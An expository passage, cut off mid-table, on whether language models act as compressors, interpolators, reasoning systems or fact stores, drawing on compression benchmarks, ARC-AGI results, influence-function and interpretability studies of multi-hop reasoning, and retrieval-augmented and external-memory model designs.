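GPT-3 gave "London" a probability of 83% after "Alan Turing was born in". If the word is treated as one token, encoding it with that probability takes $-\log_2 0.83 \approx 0.27$ bits, compared with 48 bits for its six letters in ordinary text encoding. A word with a probability of 1% takes about 6.6 bits. The total number of bits for a text is the loss that training reduces, apart from the base of the logarithm. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

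Arithmetic coding is the method that achieves these lengths, to within a bit or two for the whole text.

1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece for each possible token, as wide as the token's probability.
2. It keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token and divides that piece in the same way for the next one.
3. At the end, it writes down a short binary number that identifies the final piece.

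Delétang and colleagues illustrate this with the string "AIXI". The letter A gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. I has a probability of 60% after A, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. The whole string is encoded in seven bits. A decoder with the same model can recover the text exactly by making the same divisions and finding which piece the encoded number falls in each time.

This compression is lossless, which seems to contradict Chiang, but recovering the exact text requires both the weights and the code, and a chatbot has only the weights. Suppose the decoder receives random bits instead of the code. These bits represent a random number between 0 and 1. The probability that this number falls in a given text's interval equals the interval's width, which is the probability the model assigns to that text. Decoding random bits is therefore the same as sampling text from the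 model.

This makes Chiang's gap-filling precise. The code holds the information the model couldn't predict, and generation replaces that information with random choices. Little is lost for Turing's birthplace, which the model predicts well. But if the model gives a minor chemist's true birthplace a probability of 1%, the code needs about 6.6 bits to identify it, and without them the decoder will usually write another town. Always picking the most probable token removes the randomness but doesn't restore the missing bits.

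Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, image patches and recorded speech. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original for gzip (a standard compression program), a small model trained on part of the Wikipedia file, and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the weights |
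|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| Small model, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so it only saves space on collections far larger than one gigabyte. The image and speech results are harder to reconcile with the view that the model is a compressed copy of its training text. Chinchilla learned almost entirely from text, yet it compressed images better than PNG (58.5%), a format designed for them. It must have picked up the patterns in each image from the bytes it had just processed, which is closer to running one of Chollet's programs than to looking up an entry.

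Conversely, any compressor can serve as a predictor by giving the continuation $b$ of a text $x$ the probability $2^{\ell(x)-\ell(xb)}$, where $\ell$ is the compressed length. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to complete half-finished images, and the results were much noisier than Chinchilla's. Gzip is a generative model in this formal sense, so being a compressor isn't enough to explain why a language model's answers are good.

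Chiang gives a reason why better compression might produce something other than a store. The best way to compress a file of a million worked sums is to write a calculator, which also gets sums outside the file right. Chiang thought GPT-3 hadn't done this, because it got only about 10% of additions and subtractions with five-digit numbers right and seemed not to carry the 1. That evidence is about a model from 2020, but the calculator argument applies to any model that predicts well enough.

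Chiang also said the comparison would no longer hold if models' output became good enough to train new models. Repeatedly saving a JPEG makes it worse, and he expected the same of text. Developers now train models on such output. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that records what its agents write so that it can serve as training data. This doesn't quite show that the comparison fails, because such training can favor the attempts that solved a puzzle, and that check adds information, which resaving a picture doesn't do.

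### What interpolation rules out

For a photograph, a decoder interpolates in the grid of pixels, and we can identify a missing pixel's neighbors before the decoder runs. The space is much harder to identify for a language model. Chollet describes a series of spaces for tokens, a curve that holds the data, and a "program space" that prompts point into. A program is a function from the token space to itself, so it isn't a point in that space, and he gives no way to measure the distance between two programs.

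"Between" is also unclear. In the strict sense, a point lies between others if it is a weighted average of them,

$$p = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

Word arithmetic fails this test because "man" has a weight of −1. In the invented example, (4, 3) lies outside the triangle formed by man, woman and king. Chollet presumably means movement along the curve, which is a looser idea. The midpoint of a straight line between two points on a circle isn't on the circle, so finding what lies between two points on a curve requires knowing the curve's shape. Training determines that shape, and nobody has a description of it to check an answer against.

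Without such a map, interpolation can explain almost any answer after the fact. Chollet writes that it can lead to both generalization and hallucination. If a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Austin would be a generalization and Houston a hallucination, but both cities are close to Dallas in any reasonable space of meanings. A database join can return only Austin. Interpolation allows both answers, so it doesn't distinguish derived answers from unsupported ones.

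A continuous space does not guarantee that a small change in the prompt will make only a small change in the result. A continuous function can be very steep, and the model also has to pick actual words. BERT ranked Rome only narrowly above Florence for Conti, so a slight shift in the probabilities would have changed the answer, and in a longer text every later word would follow from the new one. A continuous space is therefore compatible with both gradual changes and abrupt ones, such as the seven triples about the Celestial Bull that appeared in two listings out of ten.

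If a model can only interpolate, it should fail on tasks far from everything it has learned, however much that is. This prediction does have some force, and Chollet has built tests of it.

### Puzzles with no near neighbors

In a February 2024 remark on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet called language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that works by memorization and interpolation. That year he also distinguished two meanings of reasoning. One is applying a memorized method, as when a student who has learned how to solve $ax + b = c$ does so with new numbers. The other is working out a method unaided, as a student who knows only the four operations of arithmetic might do for the same equation. Chollet held that language models apply memorized methods rather badly and can't work out new ones on their own. He thought they could blend stored programs, but that this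 only helps with tasks close to familiar ones. He made an exception for models inside a larger system that searches for new programs.

His test, ARC-AGI, consists of colored-grid puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. Scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Unlike those earlier models, o3 was a thinking model, which writes intermediate text before its final answer.

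Chollet called this an important jump and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" needed updating. He speculated that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning and in effect writes itself a new program in English for each puzzle. On this account, models still fail at novelty when they answer in a single pass. In January 2025 he wrote that passing ARC-AGI showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle the unfamiliar.

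Willison wondered whether o3 still counted as a language model. If every model that adapts to novelty is reclassified as something else, the theory's claim that language models can't adapt becomes impossible to disprove.

Chollet kept making predictions that could fail. He expected a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, to bring o3 below 30%, and The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that o3 barely reached 1–2%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts models into small video games without stating the rules or the goal. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models did not know what to do in these games because they were "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and every game was new to them.

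OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long sessions. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official set-up. The weights were the same, so the low scores were partly due to the loss of earlier context.

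Scores rose sharply in September, when ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up. With software that preserved its reasoning (a harness), the same model at the same level of effort scored 98.6%. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up a shorthand for planning its moves. The harness only preserved the model's own reasoning and didn't supply the rules of any game, though Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits it with the higher result. Even without the harness, Astra scored far above Sol's 7.8%.

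Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He also brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Gary Marcus, who had campaigned for years for AI that uses explicit symbolic models, found the same result "extraordinarily vindicating". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he still asks how robust the ability is.

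Astra doesn't refute what Chollet wrote in 2024, because he exempted systems that search, and Astra reasons at length before it moves. But that exemption now covers the models that people most want explained. Frieder's system, which runs on an open model, plays the same games by testing guesses about the rules and saving the confirmed ones to files, without training any weights on the test games. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. One could still describe this as interpolation between stored programs for exploring, guessing and checking, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 could be described the same way. To test that description, someone would have to say in advance which games are too far from the training data for such interpolation to work.

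## The model as a system that computes its answers

A language model can work out the slope of the line through two points even if no document it learned from mentions both. Lookup can't explain this, because there are far more pairs of points than any collection of text could list. In Chollet's account, models can do this because they store programs as well as facts, but he expected those programs to help only with tasks close to familiar ones. A stronger view is that much of what a model learns is general, consisting of procedures that work on new inputs and ways of combining facts that no document combines. Researchers have tested this view by tracing answers back to the training text and by looking for intermediate results inside models.

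### Which documents an answer depends on

One could find out whether an answer depends on a document by removing the document, training the model again and checking whether the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the outcome without retraining. It calculates how the weights would have shifted if one document had counted slightly more in training, and how much that shift would have raised or lowered the probability of the answer. For a document $x$, the score is

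$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x).$$

Here $L(x)$ is the prediction penalty on the document, $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, and $\nabla$ is the slope of each with respect to every weight. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the penalty on the whole training collection rises when the weights change. Where it rises sharply, a single document has little effect, because changing the weights to fit it would raise the penalty on the other documents.

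*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Both had the same pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. The team scored a sample of five million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 80 questions for each model. Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half needed simple mathematics, with the working written out. The smaller model did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated slopes.

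Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 highest-scoring documents for each question for its answer. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. They counted an arithmetic answer as found even if its steps appeared in separate documents, with 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the wider sample did contain answers to some of the steps, but in documents ranked below the top 500.

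The documents that ranked high for the slope questions explained how to calculate a slope. One was a JavaScript function that takes two points and computes $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$. Code or formulas for the method appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas most factual questions each depended on different documents.

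This is good evidence that the models retrieve facts but apply methods. However, the sample was only a small part of the training text, so it could have missed rare documents from which the models retrieved worked answers. Ruis and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, which are common. They also tried control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and these mostly didn't share influential documents.

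The calculation is heavily approximate. It covers only the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, and treats attention, which moves information between tokens, as fixed. It also leaves out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. One measurement didn't fit the overall pattern. In the larger model, the top few documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, but we would expect the reverse if reasoning drew on a broader set of documents. Ruis and colleagues say this may be noise.

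### From Dallas to Austin

Combining two facts is also a computation, and the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas requires only that. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "Texas" first. If it has to answer immediately, it must find both the state and its capital in a single pass, in which the prompt goes through the model's layers in order and the last layer produces the next word. Researchers call this latent two-hop reasoning, and they call the unstated link, here Texas, the bridge entity.

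A correct answer alone doesn't show that a model took two steps. Its training data may state the answer directly, or the model may have learned that "Austin" often follows "Dallas" and "capital". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to see whether it took both steps. Single units in such a network are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. The team therefore trained a substitute, made of 30 million "features", for the model's feed-forward layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept.

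For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activated features that promote "Austin". The model also used a parallel shortcut that reached "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

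That diagram describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento".

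A stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced Sacramento, so the second step must have taken the state from the first, much as a database join takes it from a shared column. When the researchers substituted places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer, so the second step may be partly specific to states.

The same team found Claude planning ahead when writing verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model had to write a second line that rhymed. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and suppressing them there changed how the line ended. The team found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

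Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that a model can combine two facts in a single pass, but not that models usually do. Similar evidence exists for at least one other model. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 27B on puzzles made of paired items with an unstated link. The model reached high accuracy after 20 examples and seemed to identify the link before the answer.

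### Where two known facts fail to combine

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to measure how often both steps occur in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" on Meta's Llama 2 models. To test the first step, they replaced another song, such as "Thriller", with "Superstition" and checked whether the internal signal for Stevie Wonder grew stronger, which it did about 70% of the time. To test the second, they boosted that signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when the prompt named Wonder directly. It did about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both steps worked together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

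These averages combine question types with very different results. For up to 23% of the types, both steps appeared in more than 80% of the prompts. Larger models were clearly better at the first step but hardly any better at the second.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, offered a reason for the weak second step. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they copied the model's internal vector for "Imagine" into a separate prompt that made the model describe whatever the vector represented. If the model described John Lennon, it had completed the first step. In the 40-layer version of Llama 2, the bridge entity (such as Lennon) first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer around layer 17.

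The study also looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. In 41% to 78% of these, depending on the model, it had found the bridge entity but not the answer (Lennon but not Yoko Ono, for example). Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes finds the bridge only after the layers that hold the second fact, and a single pass can't return to them. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, which corrected up to 66% of the failures. This is an upper limit because they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and nobody would know in advance which pair to use. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps follow the order of the layers so neatly.

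With real facts, one can rarely rule out that some page states the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. For instance, one training example stated that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned (trained further) four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. They also included 450 cases with the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts, and tested the models on 243 other cases.

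The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on two-step questions when they could write out the intermediate name, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. To test whether the facts were stored in the wrong layers, Balesni and colleagues then forced Llama 3 8B to learn the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in later ones. The model still scored at chance with the facts in the right order, so finding the intermediate name too late can't be the whole explanation.

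The same facts did combine when both were in one training document, but this may reflect a shortcut, because a model trained on Russ, Hay and Showing in sequence can learn that Showing tends to follow Russ. No such shortcut was available in a further experiment that mixed an invented fact with a real one. Llama 3 8B was taught that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, and had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. It correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required such combinations. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have answered about 65% correctly if it had combined all the facts it had learned. The model made less than a third of the combinations available to it, but the ones it made can't have appeared in its training data.

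Balesni and colleagues guess that the bridge's two roles cause the trouble. Training teaches the model to produce "Hay" in one fact and to start from it in the other, and the internal vector that is good for producing a name may be bad for looking something up. This seems plausible, but Scala has the same two roles in the mixed experiment, where the combination sometimes worked, and the difference remains unexplained.

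Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled all of the training by building small models from scratch. They trained the models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and asked questions such as when someone's friend was born. The people were split into two groups, and only one group also appeared in text that combined two facts. The table shows the percentage of two-step questions that the smallest model, with 124 million weights, answered correctly.

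| Training text for the first group | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts only | 1 | 1 |
| Added sentences that name the friend | 2 | 2 |
| Added sentences that leave the friend's name out | 54 | 1 |
| Both kinds of sentence, also written as triples | 76 | 1 |

The model trained only on single facts got 97% of one-step questions right, so it had the knowledge it needed. Karmim and colleagues conclude that people must appear in combined contexts during pretraining before a model can combine facts about them. The first group's score of 76% may overstate this ability, because some of the answers may have been stored. For example, a sentence that says when Zinedine's closest friend was born, without naming the friend, already states the two-step fact. Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine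 facts. No version got more than about 2% of three-step questions right.

They also argue that larger models wouldn't change the conclusion, which is harder to accept. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen had never appeared in a combined context either, though Scala surely had. Having seen the bridge in many settings may be enough, and a model trained on much of the web has seen most famous people and places in many settings.

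The strongest evidence for this comes from recent models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions that combine facts so unrelated that they are unlikely to appear together on any page. One asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% correctly. It could, for example, give the motto of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union equals selenium's atomic number (34, so Kansas, so "Ad astra per aspera"). Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

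Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's thinking, so he counted any reply with visible thinking as wrong. There is a small chance that some thinking went unreported and inflated Gemini's scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which doesn't have this problem, got 31% and 7%. Its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without written steps, so scores have probably risen since Greenblatt's tests.

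### A city that no document names

The Dallas and selenium examples each require two or three facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could reach a conclusion from evidence spread over thousands of documents. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and direction of a place called "City 50337" from known cities. One statement gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away so that a nearby city would not reveal its location.

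The models were trained on statements about five cities labeled with numbers, with about 5,000 statements on each. City 50337, for example, had the coordinates of Paris. None of the statements gave a city's real name, country or food. After training, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average, without any written reasoning. They also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries.

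"Paris" is a derived answer here. The label is a random number, so no page in the pretraining text could have linked it to Paris, and no fine-tuning document did. But the documents together leave only one place it can be. If $x$ is the unknown position and $c_i$ a known city, both as vectors of length 1 from the center of the Earth, then a distance $d_i$ gives the equation

$$x \cdot c_i = \cos(d_i / R),$$

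where $R$ is the Earth's radius. One distance puts the city on a circle, two circles generally cross at two points, and a third distance settles which point is right. Treutlein and colleagues added noise to the distances, but over thousands of statements the errors should largely average out. The last step, from a position to the name Paris, uses ordinary geography from pretraining.

A database could also find Paris if someone wrote a query to compare the distances with a table of coordinates. Nobody gave GPT-3.5 anything like that query, and its training only rewarded it for predicting distances and directions.

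Other tests in the study asked for the rule behind a set of numbers. A model that had seen only inputs and outputs, such as 19 and 6, could often write the function, in this case dividing by three and rounding down. Models that had seen single flips of a biased coin gave a higher probability to a bias of 0.8 when that was the true value than when the true value was 0.7. Telling these two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The coin answers don't fit as well into the division into stored, derived and unsupported answers, because flips can support a particular bias but never prove it.

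It is also unclear when the model works out an answer. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training statements into a prompt for GPT-3.5, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. They infer that the fine-tuned models identified the cities during training, not when asked. If so, the weights may store "City 50337 is Paris" in the same way as a fact the model has read, and the model then recalls it when asked, even though it was originally derived from other statements.

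Models did poorly on more complicated functions, and when they had to apply one learned function to the output of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both.

### Compared with a join

A database join works on any two rows that share a key, whether or not they were added together. A language model isn't guaranteed to be able to combine two facts stored in its weights. How well it does so in a single forward pass depends on the model and on where each fact appeared in training.

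Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on multi-step questions without written reasoning. From its weights alone, the model answered fewer than a third of the two-step questions correctly. When the prompt included tables of the facts it needed, such as Nobel Prize winners by year, and repeated both the tables and the question, the model got every two-step and three-step question right, and more than 75% of those with four steps. Most of the difficulty must therefore lie in getting the facts out of the weights in a form that the next step can use, rather than in matching them.

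The effects of a correction are also less predictable than in a database, where changing the Dallas row changes the result of the join. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model has learned a combined fact directly, changing the separate facts it combines won't change the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both a route through Texas and a shortcut that skipped it, so it isn't obvious what the model would answer after such a correction.

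Thinking removes much of this unreliability. Once a model has written "Hay", the name is part of its input, and the model can look up Hay's birthplace as an ordinary one-step question, starting again from the first layer. The number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that a network of this type can't solve some problems in a single pass, and that written steps let it solve more, though they doubt that these limits matter much in practice for models with over a hundred layers. Thinking can also help a model recall a single fact. The mathematical proofs of 2026 relied on very long chains of written steps.

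Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones, although the numbers were unrelated to the answers.

Written steps also resemble the witness for a joined row in that they list facts leading to the answer. But the model generates these steps as text, and Balesni and colleagues note that they don't always reflect how it reached the answer. Even when they do, the model recalled "Russ is married to Hay" too, and the steps don't identify the document that fact came from.

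## The case for keeping facts in a store outside the model

Claude Opus 4.5 combined facts much more reliably when the prompt supplied them than when it had to recall them. This gap favors a fourth view of language models, that they should read and combine records but not store them. Suchanek and Luu compare this to keeping an address book. People don't memorize all their friends' phone numbers, and a model doesn't need to memorize the coordinates of every city. A model without such facts might also be considerably smaller.

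### The objections of 2021 and 2023

Suchanek and Luu imagine an aircraft maker that would want more from its parts list than mostly correct answers. Its engineers have to check where an entry came from and update it when a supplier changes. Some entries may be restricted to certain employees. The list also has to be complete, so every screw on the aircraft must be on it.

Razniewski and colleagues showed that GPT-3 fell far short of such demands. When they prompted it for the town where Alan Turing died, its top answer was Warrington, but he died in Wilmslow. They suspected that the error came from reports of a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near Turing's birthplace. They couldn't confirm this because the model's weights don't record where an answer came from. A curator who wanted to fix the answer wouldn't know which document to correct, and retraining could change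 other answers unpredictably.

GPT-3 also answered questions that have no answer. When asked for the first woman on the moon, it named Sally Ride and other astronauts, none of whom landed there. Wikidata listed all 73 winners of the Turing Award at the time, whereas GPT-3's guesses mixed winners with other computer scientists, and nothing marked where the list should end.

A database administrator can usually control which users may read which tables. A model's weights have no such divisions, so anyone who can prompt the model is querying all of them. Suchanek and Luu mention this only as a security risk, noting that clever prompts can get a model to reveal private data.

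They expected better training to remove some of these weaknesses, and it has. Models now get far more facts right and more often decline to answer when they should. Reasoning step by step before answering has made them much better at combining facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) adds that training by trial and reward can improve access to facts that the weights already hold. But better models haven't weakened the objections about provenance, updating and access control, because those objections don't concern accuracy. A model could be right about every screw and still provide no record for an auditor to check. It also can't guarantee that a list is complete, so readers can't conclude anything from a part's absence.

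Razniewski and colleagues still saw uses for language models. GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's colleagues, a relation that the major knowledge bases don't record. They suggested using models to check new entries and flag suspicious ones, such as a triple crediting Leonardo da Vinci with the Turing Award. They also mentioned the reverse, in which the model looks up facts in a knowledge base.

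### Retrieval-augmented generation

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built a system of this kind in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Its store was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. The system answers a question $x$ as follows.

1. Before any question arrives, a small network turns each passage $z$ into a vector $d(z)$.
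2. Another small network turns the question into a vector $q(x)$.
3. A search program finds the $k$ passages whose vectors best match the question's. It gives each one a probability $p(z \mid x)$ proportional to $e^{d(z) \cdot q(x)}$.
4. A language model called BART, with 400 million weights, reads the question together with one passage at a time. For each passage, it computes the probability of an answer $y$.
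5. The system adds up these probabilities, weighting each by the probability of its passage.

As a formula, this is

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x) \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token. Suppose the search returns two passages with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9 after reading one and 0.4 after reading the other, the total is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$. In a second version, the system takes the sum separately for each token, so that one answer can draw on several passages. Many later systems drop the sum and put all the passages into one prompt.

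Training adjusts BART and the network that encodes questions using only questions and their correct answers, with no labels for which passage the system should retrieve. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the system answered 44.5% of questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for a closed-book model with 11 billion weights.

To test whether the system's knowledge could be updated, Lewis and colleagues asked it about 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the matching copy, but only 12% and 4% with the wrong one. Changing the store therefore changed most of the answers without any retraining, though the system still failed to name almost a third of the 2018 leaders with the matching copy.

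### What a cited passage guarantees

The system retrieves passages and then generates an answer. Lewis and colleagues found that it correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A program that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero on these items, though some of the passages may have contained useful clues.

In one sentence from their examples, a passage prompted the model to name a book and the weights completed the title. Asked to write a quiz clue about Hemingway, the system named *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. A passage about each novel strongly influenced the first word of its title, but no passage had much influence after that. BART without any passages also completed the first title when given only "The Sun".

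A citation beside an answer shows what the model had in its prompt, which may not be where the answer came from. The cited passage may state or imply the answer, but the answer may also have come from the model's weights, and the passage may not support it or may even contradict it. Software can trace a joined row in a database back to the rows that produced it, but it can't do this for a generated sentence, so someone has to read the passage and check.

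### Looking up every word

A nearest-neighbor language model consults its store before every token. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built such a store by running a trained model over a collection of text. At each position, they saved the model's internal vector for the preceding words, together with the word that came next. When the model later has to predict a word, a search program finds the saved vectors closest to its current one. Each neighbor votes for the word that followed it, with a weight of $e^{-d}$ for a neighbor at distance $d$. The system scales the votes into a probability distribution and mixes it with the model's own:

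$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x).$$

For example, a model asked for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti might give Rome a probability of 0.30 and Florence 0.25 (all numbers here are invented). The three nearest contexts in the store are at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and the words that followed them are Florence, Florence and Rome. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so the neighbors' distribution gives Florence 0.91 and Rome 0.09. With $\lambda = 0.25$, Florence gets $0.25 \times 0.91 + 0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.42$ and Rome gets about 0.25, so the top answer changes from Rome to Florence, which is correct.

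It could also have made the guess worse, because a neighbor only has to be similar to the question, not match it as a database row must. If the nearest contexts had been about other Italian composers born in Rome, the same arithmetic would have favored Rome even more.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Adding a store made from the model's own training text lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 18.65 to 16.12. The store helped mostly with names, facts and other rare patterns. This improvement is surprising because the model had already been trained on that text. To test whether the store simply makes up for too little memorization, *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) trained a model on the same text for many more rounds and mixed in its predictions instead of the store's,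 which helped very little.

A larger store could replace training on more data. A model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59, and training on about 3 billion tokens lowered this to 15.17. Adding a search over the 3 billion tokens to the first model, without training it further, lowered its perplexity to 13.73.

### Leaving facts out of the weights

In both designs, the model has already learned many of the facts it looks up. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this during pretraining. They wanted the weights to hold general knowledge, such as the fact that people have a mother and a birthplace, and a database to hold specific facts, such as Napoleon's birth in Ajaccio. Later work calls these models limited memory language models.

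They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents and trained a smaller model to do the same for a 3-billion-token collection of Wikipedia text. This produced 54.6 million triples and inserted a database query into the text before each fact. During pretraining, the penalty skips the words that the database returns:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $M$ is the set of their positions. The model is therefore under no pressure to predict "Ajaccio", but it does learn to write the query that fetches it.

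A model with 382 million weights and an outside store of facts wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the claims had support, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0%. On a set of fill-in facts from LAMA, the right word was among the first five predicted words 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. But the first token was right about equally often (34.6% compared with 34.5%), so the gain depends heavily on how answers are scored. In a comparison on a similar-sized model, ordinary retrieval with whole Wikipedia articles did better than the fact store on the fill-in facts (75.8% compared with 58.7%) but worse on biographies.

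In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the triples because much of what people write doesn't fit into subject, relation and object. Their store holds short stretches of text, each linked to its source document. To look up a fact, the model produces a special marker, and its internal vector at that point serves as the query. The system inserts the closest stored text, and the model continues. To train this search, the researchers paired every fact in the training text with a question and trained the vector at the marker to match the question's vector.

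The table gives their scores, in percent, for models with 360 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The first three tests consist of short questions. Those in PopQA are about obscure subjects, and those in SimpleQA are deliberately difficult. The other tests are the fill-in facts and the biographies.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | Fill-in facts | Biographies |
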